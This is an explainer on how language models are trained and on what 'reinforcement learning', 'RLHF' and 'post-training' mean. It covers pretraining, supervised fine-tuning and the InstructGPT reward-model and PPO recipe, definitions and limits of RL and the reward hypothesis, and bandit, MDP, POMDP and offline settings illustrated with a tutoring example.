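# What "Reinforcement Learning", "RLHF" and "Post-Training" Mean

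## How language models are trained: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a score, and changes so that later attempts score higher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of doing this when the scores have to come from people's judgments. It became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. Post-training is a looser term for the training that turns a raw language model into something like ChatGPT. Researchers use all three terms in both narrow and broad senses, which cover different training procedures.

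### Pretraining and the base model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a passage, software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

A language model learns its probabilities during pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of text from web pages, books and code. At each position in the text, they adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. They do this by minimizing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300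 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Models are now usually trained on 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens, according to Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF.

Researchers call the result a base model. A base model continues documents, and a question is the beginning of a document. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes real cases from GPT-3. Given a short program and asked what one of its variables was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. Asked in French for a story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, it produced three more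 story assignments.

They chose those prompts to illustrate the point, and add that GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time. So the base model often has the knowledge to answer but doesn't do so reliably. A user can get around this by writing a prompt whose natural continuation is an answer, such as a few solved questions followed by a new one. Base models have also become more flexible since GPT-3, which Lambert attributes to better mixtures of training data, including data that developers add late in pretraining.

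### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest fix is to show the model examples of answers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and continue training the model on this selected text. They use the same loss as in pretraining but apply it only to the responses, masking the prompts so that the model does not learn to predict what users will ask. Lambert adds that the training steps are also smaller, with a learning rate usually one or two orders of magnitude below that of pretraining. After SFT, the model answers the question about France with "The capital of France is Paris."

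SFT trains a model to imitate demonstrations, which has several weaknesses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the loss does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice among synonyms. The loss also pushes the model towards every demonstration, including the poor ones, and nothing in the data marks a response as bad. Finally, somebody has to write each demonstration, which limits SFT on tasks where people can recognize good work much more easily than they can produce it.

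### Learning from a score

RL trains a model with scores instead of demonstrations. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. A language model fits this definition, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) treated it as a policy in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In their setup, the situation is the prompt x, the action is the whole response y, and the probability of the response, π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. (One can also treat each token as an action.) A reward r(x, y) is a number that scores the response without showing what the right response would have been.

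The goal is to maximize expected reward, the average score over the prompts and the responses the policy would give to them. Suppose a policy answers a prompt with a bad response (reward 0) 80% of the time and a good response (reward 1) 20% of the time. Its expected reward on that prompt is 0.2. Training should move probability from the bad response to the good one.

The trouble is that a score arrives as a bare number, with no indication of which parameters to change. Policy-gradient methods get round this by sampling. The policy writes a response, something scores it, and the parameters θ then move according to

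Δθ ∝ r(x, y) · ∇θ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the direction of parameter change that makes the sampled response more probable. The first factor sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative score reverses it. Averaged over many samples, these steps move the parameters towards higher expected reward.

In practice, developers subtract a baseline from the score, typically an estimate of the policy's average score. The difference is called the advantage. If responses to a prompt score 1 on average, a response that scores 3 has an advantage of 2 and becomes more likely, while one that scores −1 becomes less likely. As long as the baseline does not depend on the response, subtracting it makes the steps much less noisy without changing their average direction.

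The update uses only responses that the policy sampled. If all of them are bad, the scores can still rank them, but there is no good response to reinforce. This is a major reason developers apply RL to a model that already answers questions fairly well.

### The InstructGPT recipe of 2022

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI combined these pieces in three steps to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers and took most of their prompts from what customers had typed into an earlier version of the system.

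| Step | Training prompts | Who writes the responses | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. SFT | 12,725 | Labelers | The responses |
| 2. Reward model | 33,207 | Mostly the SFT models | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses per prompt |
| 3. RL with PPO | 31,144 | The model in training | No new labels |

The first step is SFT, described above. The second is to train a reward model to score responses in place of human judges, because RL needs far more scores than 40 people can supply. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were several times as many training pairs as prompts. OpenAI made the reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number, then training it on these pairs.

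To turn "A is better than B" into numbers, they used a formula that goes by the name Bradley-Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two responses have equal scores, the probability that a labeler prefers either one is 50%. The probability that a labeler prefers the higher-scored response is 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap between scores. The zero point is therefore a convention, and OpenAI set it at the average score of the labelers' own demonstrations.

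The formula assumes that every response has one underlying strength on which all judges roughly agree. This is only a rough approximation, since the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models matched the preferences of the labelers who supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of other labelers 70% of the time. The score also reflects what the labelers were told to favor. For example, when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to score hedging highly because they had instructed labelers to reward humility.

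In the third step, the SFT model becomes the policy. In each episode, it receives a customer's prompt, writes a response, and gets one score from the reward model for the whole response, which ends the episode. OpenAI ran 256,000 episodes, about eight per prompt. The training examples are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained generates them, whereas humans wrote the examples for the first step in advance.

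The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method with some additions. One addition is a value function, a second network that estimates the final score from a partial response. These estimates let PPO give each token its own advantage instead of crediting all tokens equally. This addresses the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which of many earlier choices deserve credit for a later reward.

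PPO also limits how much the policy can gain from any one batch of samples. It divides each token's probability under the current policy by its probability when the policy generated the sample, and OpenAI set the limit on this ratio at 20% above or below 1. For example, if a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 brings no further benefit until the policy generates new samples.

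The policy does not maximize the reward model's score alone. The objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The first term is expected reward, and it pulls the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The second term, the KL penalty, is a charge for moving away from the starting point. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes a response than the SFT model did. The number β is the price per unit. OpenAI used 0.02, so a response that had become a thousand times likelier cost 0.14 points of reward, which is cheap next to a gap of 1.

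Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for penalizing the policy as it moves away from the original model. The penalty keeps its responses varied, whereas maximizing reward alone tends to produce only one kind of response. It also keeps the responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores for other text are unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier measured the trade-off between reward and natural writing using a reward they knew exactly, the score from a classifier for positive sentiment. The further they let the policy move from the original model, the higher the reward and the less natural the writing.

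The models that OpenAI named InstructGPT are the textbook case of RLHF, but part of their "RL" stage was ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text, which is not RL. OpenAI added it because PPO on its own made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension. The team used eight times as many pretraining examples as RL episodes.

The results made the method famous. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. RL accounted for only part of the improvement, since a well-chosen prompt improved on plain GPT-3, SFT improved on that, and PPO improved on SFT. Training the largest model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation,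 against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), suggests that this small amount of training mostly "unlocks" abilities the base model already had.

### One label, several procedures

OpenAI said at ChatGPT's release that it had used the same methods with slight differences in data collection, and for a while the three steps were the standard account of how to make a chatbot. Later recipes have more stages and use far more data, as Lambert recounts, but the vocabulary still comes from the 2022 version, and many people still picture that version when they read "RLHF".

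According to a footnote in OpenAI's 2022 announcement, the InstructGPT models available to customers used a "similar but slightly different training method" to the one in the paper, though they had the same name and were trained on the same human feedback data. Other methods differ more from the paper's. A developer can train on human preferences without building a reward model, or use one only to select good responses for another round of SFT. An AI model can supply the judgments instead of people. A program that checks whether answers are correct can supply the reward, without using anyone's preferences.

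People have called each of these procedures "RL", "RLHF" or "post-training", but the procedures differ in who writes the responses, where the score comes from, how training assigns credit and how far the model moves from its starting point. The question is which of these features each label requires, and which claims about AI safety stop being true when a feature changes.

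## Reinforcement learning as a problem, a set of methods and a field

"Reinforcement learning" is the oldest of the three labels, and the one whose definition researchers have argued over most carefully. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) use the name for a problem, a class of methods that work well on that problem, and the field that studies both. They find a single name convenient but warn readers to keep the three apart, and they attribute "many confusions" to mixing up problems and methods.

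Pole balancing, a task from their history of the field, shows the difference. A pole is hinged to a cart, and a controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart back and forth. In 1964 Widrow and Smith trained a controller using a teacher that could already balance the pole. In 1968 Michie and Chambers gave their controller only a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track. The task was much the same, but only Michie and Chambers used a reinforcement learning method.

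In their survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), Kaelbling, Littman and Moore use the name more narrowly, for the problem of an agent that has to learn how to behave through trial and error in a changing environment. They call RL "a class of problems, rather than ... a set of techniques". By that definition, PPO, an algorithm used to train InstructGPT, is a technique for solving RL problems rather than RL itself. When developers say they "did RL" on a language model, though, they usually mean that they ran a certain kind of algorithm.

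Sutton and Barto define an RL method as any effective way of solving RL problems, so both accounts depend on what makes a problem an RL problem.

### Trial and error, and delayed reward

Sutton and Barto name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two most important distinguishing features of RL. In trial-and-error search, nobody tells the learner which action to take, so it has to find out by trying. With delayed reward, an action can change the situations that follow, and through them all later rewards.

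Donald Michie's MENACE, a tic-tac-toe player from the early 1960s, had both features and needed no computer. It had one matchbox for each position in the game, filled with beads whose colors stood for the possible moves. To choose a move, an operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used in play or took beads away, depending on the result. The random draws were the trials, and the reward was delayed because an early move gained or lost beads based on a result several moves later.

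Delayed reward is typical of RL but not necessary. A gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts must try them to find the best one, but pulling one lever doesn't change the situation the gambler faces next. Kaelbling and colleagues explicitly say this problem fits their definition of RL, and Sutton and Barto use it to introduce the subject.

Search is harder to do without. In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich explain why with two everyday searches. Someone looking for a name in a telephone directory can stop when they find it, because the name is recognizable on its own. Someone walking around to find the best mobile phone reception can't tell which spot is best without comparing it with others, so they have to visit some worse spots too. A learner therefore has to divide its time between actions that have worked so far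 and actions that might work better.

### Evaluative and instructive feedback

An RL learner has to search because its feedback is evaluative, which means that it scores the action taken but doesn't show whether another action would have scored higher. Instructive feedback gives the correct action, regardless of what the learner did. Sutton and Barto call the use of evaluative rather than instructive feedback the most important difference between RL and other types of learning. Barto and Dietterich base the distinction on whether trainers can supply examples of good behavior or only scores for attempts.

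A system that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes can be trained with supervised learning or RL. When the image is a 7, a supervised learner receives the label "7" whatever it guessed, so it can immediately make "7" more likely and the other nine labels less likely. An RL learner has to guess, and is then told only whether the guess was right. If it guesses uniformly at random, it is right one time in ten. The other nine times, it rules out one label and still has nine to choose from. The label provides 3.3 bits of information, while "right" or "wrong" after a uniform guess provides 0.47 bits on average, about a seventh as much.

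The simplest policy-gradient method learns even less from a wrong guess. If the reward is 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", and there is no baseline, a wrong guess changes nothing, so nine in ten updates are zero at the start of training. If the learner initially gives the correct label for an image a probability of only 0.001, it will take about a thousand guesses on average to get the first useful update on that image.

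*The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) compares the error rates of learners that are told the correct label with those of learners told only whether their guess was right. If some rule available to the learner labels every example correctly, then with k classes right-or-wrong feedback multiplies the error rate by at most 8·k·log k. If no available rule is perfect, the factor is about √k, ignoring logarithms. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) improves the first result by showing that the worst-case factor is proportional to k for learners that randomize their guesses. The increase is manageable with ten digits, but when the "label" is a whole paragraph, k is enormous, which is one more reason to begin RL with a model that already answers fairly well.

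People have often confused RL with supervised learning. The neural network pioneers Rosenblatt, and Widrow and Hoff, wrote about rewards and punishments around 1960, but Sutton and Barto point out that the systems these pioneers studied were supervised. Some textbooks have described supervised networks as learning by "trial and error" because the networks use their errors to adjust themselves. But that error is the difference between the network's output and a known correct answer, which an RL learner is not given. In a handbook article also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto reports that some researchers class RL as supervised, because a reward is a kind of supervision, and others as unsupervised, because a reward is not a label. Barto sees some truth in both views but thinks RL is different from either.

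### Four hard cases

MENACE is RL in both problem and method, while ordinary training of a digit classifier on labels is RL in neither. The following cases are harder to classify.

| Case | Is the problem RL? | Is the method RL? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with a fully known model | No | Only on the broadest definition |
| Evolutionary search for a good policy | Yes | Disputed |
| A policy-gradient method on a labelled dataset | No, unless someone hides the labels | Yes |
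| Learning to drive by imitating a driver | Yes | No |

Sutton and Barto's example of a robot that collects empty cans illustrates planning. The robot earns 1 point per can and loses 3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. If a search on a low battery ends half the time with two cans and half the time with a rescue, the expected reward is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. Recharging earns 0 and always ends with a full battery, so the robot should recharge. Anyone who knows these probabilities can work this out without running the robot, but a robot that doesn't know them has to run its battery flat a few times to learn it.

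Dynamic programming is a family of methods that do such calculations for larger problems by working back from later rewards to earlier choices. Sutton and Barto formalize the RL problem as the control of an incompletely known system, which excludes the case where everything is known, and Barto and Dietterich likewise call that case "more of a planning problem". Sutton and Barto still count dynamic programming as an RL method. They admit that this feels "a little unnatural", but argue that the theory for known and unknown systems is nearly the same. That is a good reason to cover both in one textbook, but a weaker reason to say that the robot's behavior came from reinforcement, since the robot never tried anything. A simulator in principle contains the same information as the table of probabilities, but the learner has to act in it to get that information, and researchers ordinarily call this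 RL.

Researchers disagree about whether evolutionary search counts as RL. To improve at tic-tac-toe, an evolutionary method plays many games with one fixed policy, counts the wins, does the same for other policies, and then makes random variations of the winners. Kaelbling and colleagues list this as one of the two main strategies for solving RL problems. Sutton and Barto do not consider genetic algorithms by themselves to be RL systems. They object that the method ignores what happens within each game, so a winning policy gets credit even for moves it never played. But they concede that evolution can work well when there are few policies to search, or when the learner can't sense the full state of its environment. Their exclusion of genetic algorithms is hard to reconcile with their definition of an RL method as any effective way of solving RL problems. They seem to also require that the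 system learn during the interaction, from particular actions and their results.

The labelled dataset is the reverse of the pole-balancing teacher: an RL method on a supervised problem. Let p be the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label. With a reward of 1 for a correct guess, the expected reward is p itself. Supervised learning maximizes log p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two directions of parameter change:

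RL: ∇p  supervised: ∇log p = (1/p) · ∇p

For any single example, supervised learning and RL push the model in the same direction and differ only in how strongly they push. The supervised push is 1.1 times as strong as the RL push when p is 0.9, and 100 times as strong when p is 0.01. Supervised learning therefore gives far more weight to examples that the model gets wrong.

The difference can be small in code. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and is right once. A basic policy-gradient method adds up the gradients that make the correct answers more likely and divides by ten, the number of attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing by one, the number of successes. As the number of attempts per question grows, its average update approaches the supervised one. On mathematical reasoning tasks, this change made test-time sampling up to 20 times more efficient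 than with GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method.

Barto and Dietterich observe that anyone can turn a supervised task into an RL task by using the loss to define a reward, though they can't see why anyone would want to, since the new task is harder. The reverse is not possible in general, because you can't tell which action is best from scores for only the actions tried. A developer with a labelled dataset has a supervised problem, but creates an RL problem for the learner by withholding the labels. Because a classifier outputs a probability for every label, a developer who knows the correct label can also compute the gradient of its probability, ∇p, exactly, and so still maximize expected reward but without trial and error.

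Driving is a clear RL problem, since each turn of the wheel affects where the car will be next. Barto and Dietterich describe a learner that instead uses supervised learning to imitate a human driver from recorded pairs of road position and steering action, and they explain why this is risky. A good driver never puts the right wheels off the road, so the recordings contain no example of how to get back. One error can take the car into a position the learner has no training for, where further errors are likely. A learner that is right 99.99% of the time and steers ten times a second will make three or four errors an hour. Developers can reduce this risk, as the ALVINN driving project did by generating artificial examples of a car far off course. An RL learner gets a large negative reward for crashing and can learn to keep away from the edge. It can also surpass its teachers. Backgammon experts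 changed how they played certain positions after studying the policy of TD-Gammon, an RL program.

Defining an RL method as anything that effectively solves RL problems is also too broad, since it would include imitation whenever imitation worked. A better test is whether the learner's behavior changes because of scores for things it tried itself. Imitation and dynamic programming on a known model fail this test, while a policy-gradient method passes even on a labelled dataset. Evolutionary search passes if a whole policy counts as the thing tried. Filtered fine-tuning, in which a model writes the examples and a score only selects among them, is harder to classify. Barto and Dietterich themselves doubt that definitive definitions are useful, given how far modern algorithms blur these lines. Their view is reasonable for someone choosing an algorithm, but less so for someone who infers from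 the label "RL" how a trained system will behave.

### The reward hypothesis

The range of problems that count as RL depends on what a reward can express. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. For chess, the number could be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For a robot learning to walk, it could be proportional to forward motion. If the hypothesis is right, every task with a goal can be framed as an RL problem. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if, in addition, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving RL would be sufficient for building AI.

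Even if the hypothesis is true and a suitable reward exists, it may still be hard to find. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a designer gives a robot +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, and the robot shows no improvement. The total reward is 1 whether the escape takes ten steps or ten thousand. A reward of −1 per step would give faster escapes a higher total.

For some goals the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is to take a fixed action in each situation, the reward can be +1 for that action and −1 for any other. But whoever writes this reward already knows the right action in every situation and could have supplied those actions as labels. Such a reward can also be written for a system trained entirely by imitation, so finding a reward that describes a system's behavior is not evidence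 that an RL method produced it.

Rewards in RL are usually Markov, meaning that they depend on the current situation and action (and possibly the next situation) but not on earlier history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that such rewards cannot express every task. This holds whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole sequences of events.

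One of their counterexamples reduces to simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent visits two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and has to press a different color in each. Let the rewards be a for red and b for green in the first room, and c for red and d for green in the second. The two acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c, and the two unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of rewards makes both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

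For a similar reason, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal in every square, so a zigzag is optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If the mixture is optimal, the three moves must be equally good, so playing rock every time is also optimal.

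Such cases also turn up in random samples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and at nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a reward when one exists and reports when none does. The algorithm needs a description of the environment, though, and a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

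Bowling and colleagues asked instead what a goal has to be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They proved that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent (completeness).
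- Preferences do not go in circles (transitivity).
- Mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better (independence).
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
- Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 (temporal γ-indifference).

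The first four are the classic conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern for representing preferences by expected utility. They already guarantee a reward of a sort, since each step can pay out the resulting change in utility, but working out that payment may require a memory of everything that has happened. The fifth condition removes the need for memory. With it, the utility u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is

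u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

so the reward r(t) depends on that step alone.

The two-room task breaks the fifth condition, which allows an earlier step to weaken or even remove a later preference, but not to reverse it. After pressing red the agent should prefer green, and after pressing green it should prefer red. An ordinary reward works if the first press is counted as part of the agent's current situation. The same remedy covers some forms of caution. For example, an agent might receive 0 or 1 at random, then choose between 0 and 1, and dislike variation in the total enough to choose whichever number it didn't get. An ordinary reward can produce this behavior if the agent's current situation includes the first number. However, including longer histories gives the learner many more situations to learn about.

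No reward, even one that depends on the whole history, can represent a goal that puts a hard limit on an average. Suppose a company wants to make as much profit as possible while keeping its average emissions under a cap. Plan A earns 1 and exactly meets the cap. Plan B earns 3 but exceeds the cap by one unit, so the company prefers A. Plan C earns nothing and stays one unit below the cap. Now suppose the company must choose between a coin flip between A and C and a coin flip between B and C. The first earns 0.5 on average, and the second earns 1.5 and just meets the cap, so the company prefers the second. This reversal violates independence, which preferences must satisfy for a reward to represent them. Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that constrained goals can also violate continuity.

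Completeness can be doubted for a different reason. Someone may have no view on how much justice is worth how much mercy, which is different from being indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that accepting the reward hypothesis limits us to encoding goals without such incomparable values, and recommends being open to other ways of describing an agent's goals. One alternative is to keep several rewards separate. Bowling and colleagues agree that this can express more, but reply that it does so by giving up at least one of the conditions.

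Psychological evidence shows that people's choices often violate the conditions, but Bowling and colleagues distinguish how people behave from what their goals are, and their theorem concerns goals that someone can state rationally. This makes the hypothesis conditional, and its significance depends largely on whether the five conditions are a fair account of rationality. They may not be, since it would be odd to call a company irrational for having an emissions cap.

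## The problem settings that go by the name reinforcement learning

Researchers use "reinforcement learning" for many different learning problems. These differ mainly in whether actions affect later situations, how much of the situation the learner can see, whether it can gather its own data, and where the objective comes from. A setting's name usually specifies only one of these. For example, "offline RL" means the learner has a fixed dataset, but the task could have one step or many.

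A program that tutors school students in mathematics could face any of these problems, depending on how its developers set it up.

| Setting | Program observes | Program chooses | Score | Program maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-armed bandit | Nothing about the student | One of ten lessons | Quiz after the lesson | Average quiz score |
| Contextual bandit | A placement test | A lesson for that student | Quiz after the lesson | Average quiz score, given the test |
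| MDP | Everything relevant about what the student knows | The next step of the course | Each exercise | Discounted total over the course |
| Partially observed MDP | The student's answers | The next step of the course | Each exercise | Discounted total over the course |
| Offline RL | Records of human tutors' courses | A policy for later use | Each recorded exercise | Discounted total once in use |
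| Inverse RL | An expert tutor's choices | A reward that would explain them | None | Fit to the expert's choices |
| Preference-based RL | Which of two lessons a teacher prefers | The next step of the course | None, only comparisons | Total of the reward behind the preferences |
| Assistance game | The student's work and a teacher's actions | The next step, or a question to the teacher | One that the program can't see | The teacher's own reward |

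### How far ahead the objective reaches

A multi-armed bandit has k actions, each of which gives a random reward from its own fixed distribution. The value of an action is its average reward, q(a) = E[R | a]. These averages are unknown at the start, and the learner tries to collect as much reward as it can while estimating them. For example, the tutoring program might give each new student one of ten introductory lessons and use the score on a short quiz as the reward.

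Sutton and Barto tested a learner that doesn't explore on 2,000 randomly generated bandit problems with ten actions each. This greedy learner always picks the action with the highest average reward so far. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, the best action did badly the first few times and the learner never went back to it. The greedy learner averaged a reward of about 1 per step, when the best possible was about 1.55. A learner that picked at random 10% of the time usually found the best action, but because it kept exploring, it could choose that action at most 91% of the time. Exploring 1% of the time raises this limit to 99.1%, but the learner improves more slowly.

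A contextual bandit adds a context x, which the learner sees before it acts. The reward depends on both the context and the action, but the action doesn't affect the next context. Suppose half the students are beginners and half are advanced. Lesson 1 works for 10% of beginners and 90% of advanced students, and lesson 2 works for 20% and 80% (these success rates come from one of Sutton and Barto's exercises). A program that can't tell the students apart succeeds half the time whichever lesson it gives. With a placement test, it can give lesson 2 to beginners and lesson 1 to advanced students, and succeed 55% of the time.

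Sutton and Barto place contextual bandits between the simple bandit and the "full" RL problem, in which actions also affect the next situation. The usual model of the full problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple

M = (S, A, T, d₀, r, γ)

where S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, d₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states, r(s, a) is the reward, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. The learner maximizes the expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards:

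G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The discount factor is part of the problem definition, so changing it can change which policy is best.

In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action, as a Markov reward does. Sutton and Barto describe this as a restriction on the state, which has to include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if students forget skills, the tutoring program's state has to include how long ago the student practiced each one.

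A choice between two actions shows how an MDP differs from a bandit. A student is stuck on an exercise. Action A, showing the answer, gives a reward of 1 now because the student copies it correctly, but leads to a state from which the expected return is 0 because the student has learned nothing. Action B, letting the student struggle, gives a reward of 0 now but leads to a state from which the expected return is 3.

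| Objective | A: show the answer | B: let the student struggle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 0 | A |
| Many steps, γ = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | B |

The many-step learner picks B whenever γ is above 1/3. A one-step learner is the special case γ = 0, which Sutton and Barto call "myopic". They point out that a myopic learner can still maximize the full return if its actions affect only the immediate reward. In this example, action A also leaves the student worse prepared, whichever learner chooses it, but only the many-step objective counts effects on later states.

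That conclusion depends on what the score measures. If the developers score each action with a test a month later, they might give A a 0 and B a 3. A one-step learner would then pick B, because the immediate reward already includes the later effect. To tell whether the training process rewards influence over the future, you need to know both when the developers measure the score and over how many steps the learner adds up rewards.

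Looking further ahead also makes learning harder, because the program has to work out which of its actions led to a reward, a problem called credit assignment. In a bandit, each reward results from one action, but when a student passes an exam after fifty exercises, any of the program's fifty choices may have helped.

### How much the learner can see

A real tutoring program observes only a student's answers, not what the student knows, and a correct answer may be a lucky guess. A partially observed MDP (POMDP) covers this case by adding to the tuple a set of observations O and a function E(o | s) that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Rewards still depend on the true state, but the program has to choose its actions based on what it has observed.

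Suppose a student has a 50% chance of understanding fractions. A student who understands them answers a four-choice question correctly 90% of the time, and one who doesn't is right 25% of the time. After two correct answers, the probability that the student understands is 93%. After a wrong answer followed by a correct one, it is 32%. The latest observation is a correct answer in both cases, but the program should probably move on in the first case and explain again in the second.

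*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* recounts that every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. This result doesn't carry over to POMDPs, where a policy that depends only on the current observation can be much worse than one with a memory. The program can summarize its memory as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. This turns the problem back into an MDP with beliefs in place of states, but the new problem is far larger. If a student either has or lacks each of 20 skills, a belief consists of 1,048,576 probabilities, one for each possible state.

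Partial observation also gives the program a reason to ask diagnostic questions. Asking a question can be the best action even if it teaches the student nothing and earns no reward, provided the answer will improve the program's later choices. In a fully observed MDP with known probabilities and rewards, the program never has a reason to take an action just to gain information.

### Whether the learner can gather data

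So far the program has been learning by trying things on students. Levine and colleagues distinguish three ways a learner can get its data. In the classic online case, the current policy collects data, the algorithm updates the policy, and the new policy collects more. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from data that other policies collected, typically earlier versions of the same policy, but most still collect new data. In offline RL, the learner has a fixed dataset that some other policy collected, and can't add to it. Offline RL is therefore a special case of off-policy learning. Older papers also call it "batch" or "fully off-policy" RL.

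Levine and colleagues say that online data is expensive in education, among other areas. An untrained tutoring program learning online would experiment on real students, whereas an offline program could start from records of human tutors. But the offline program can't explore, so if no tutor in the records tried a certain approach, the program can't learn whether it works.

A less obvious problem is that the program may come to believe that an untried approach works well. Many off-policy algorithms learn Q(s, a), an estimate of the return after taking action a in state s. Q-learning, the best-known of them, repeatedly moves this estimate towards

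r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state. Suppose the recorded tutors either explained a rule, with a true value of 2, or gave a hint, with a true value of 1. They never skipped a chapter, which has a true value of −1. A neural network still produces some number for skipping. If that number is 4, the maximum selects it, and the action that led to this state gets credit for 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 instead of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An online program would now skip a chapter, see the bad result and correct the estimate. An offline program never gets the correction, and the error spreads back to earlier states.

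Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. In one experiment, they trained two learners to control a simulated hopping robot, using the same algorithm and the same data. The learner that hadn't chosen the actions in the data did much worse in every trial than the one that had. Another experiment showed that the quality of the data was not the main problem. An offline learner given a million steps from a trained expert soon switched to actions the expert hadn't taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

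Their remedy is to consider only actions similar to those in the data. In a simplified setting where the result of every action is certain, they prove that this version of Q-learning does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any state in the dataset. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested a range of methods on Atari video games, with data from a single policy each time, and found that existing algorithms did worse than both an online learner and the policy that had collected the data. A variant of the restricted method did best. Data from one policy is a hard test because it has little variety, but records from a school with a fixed curriculum might be similar.

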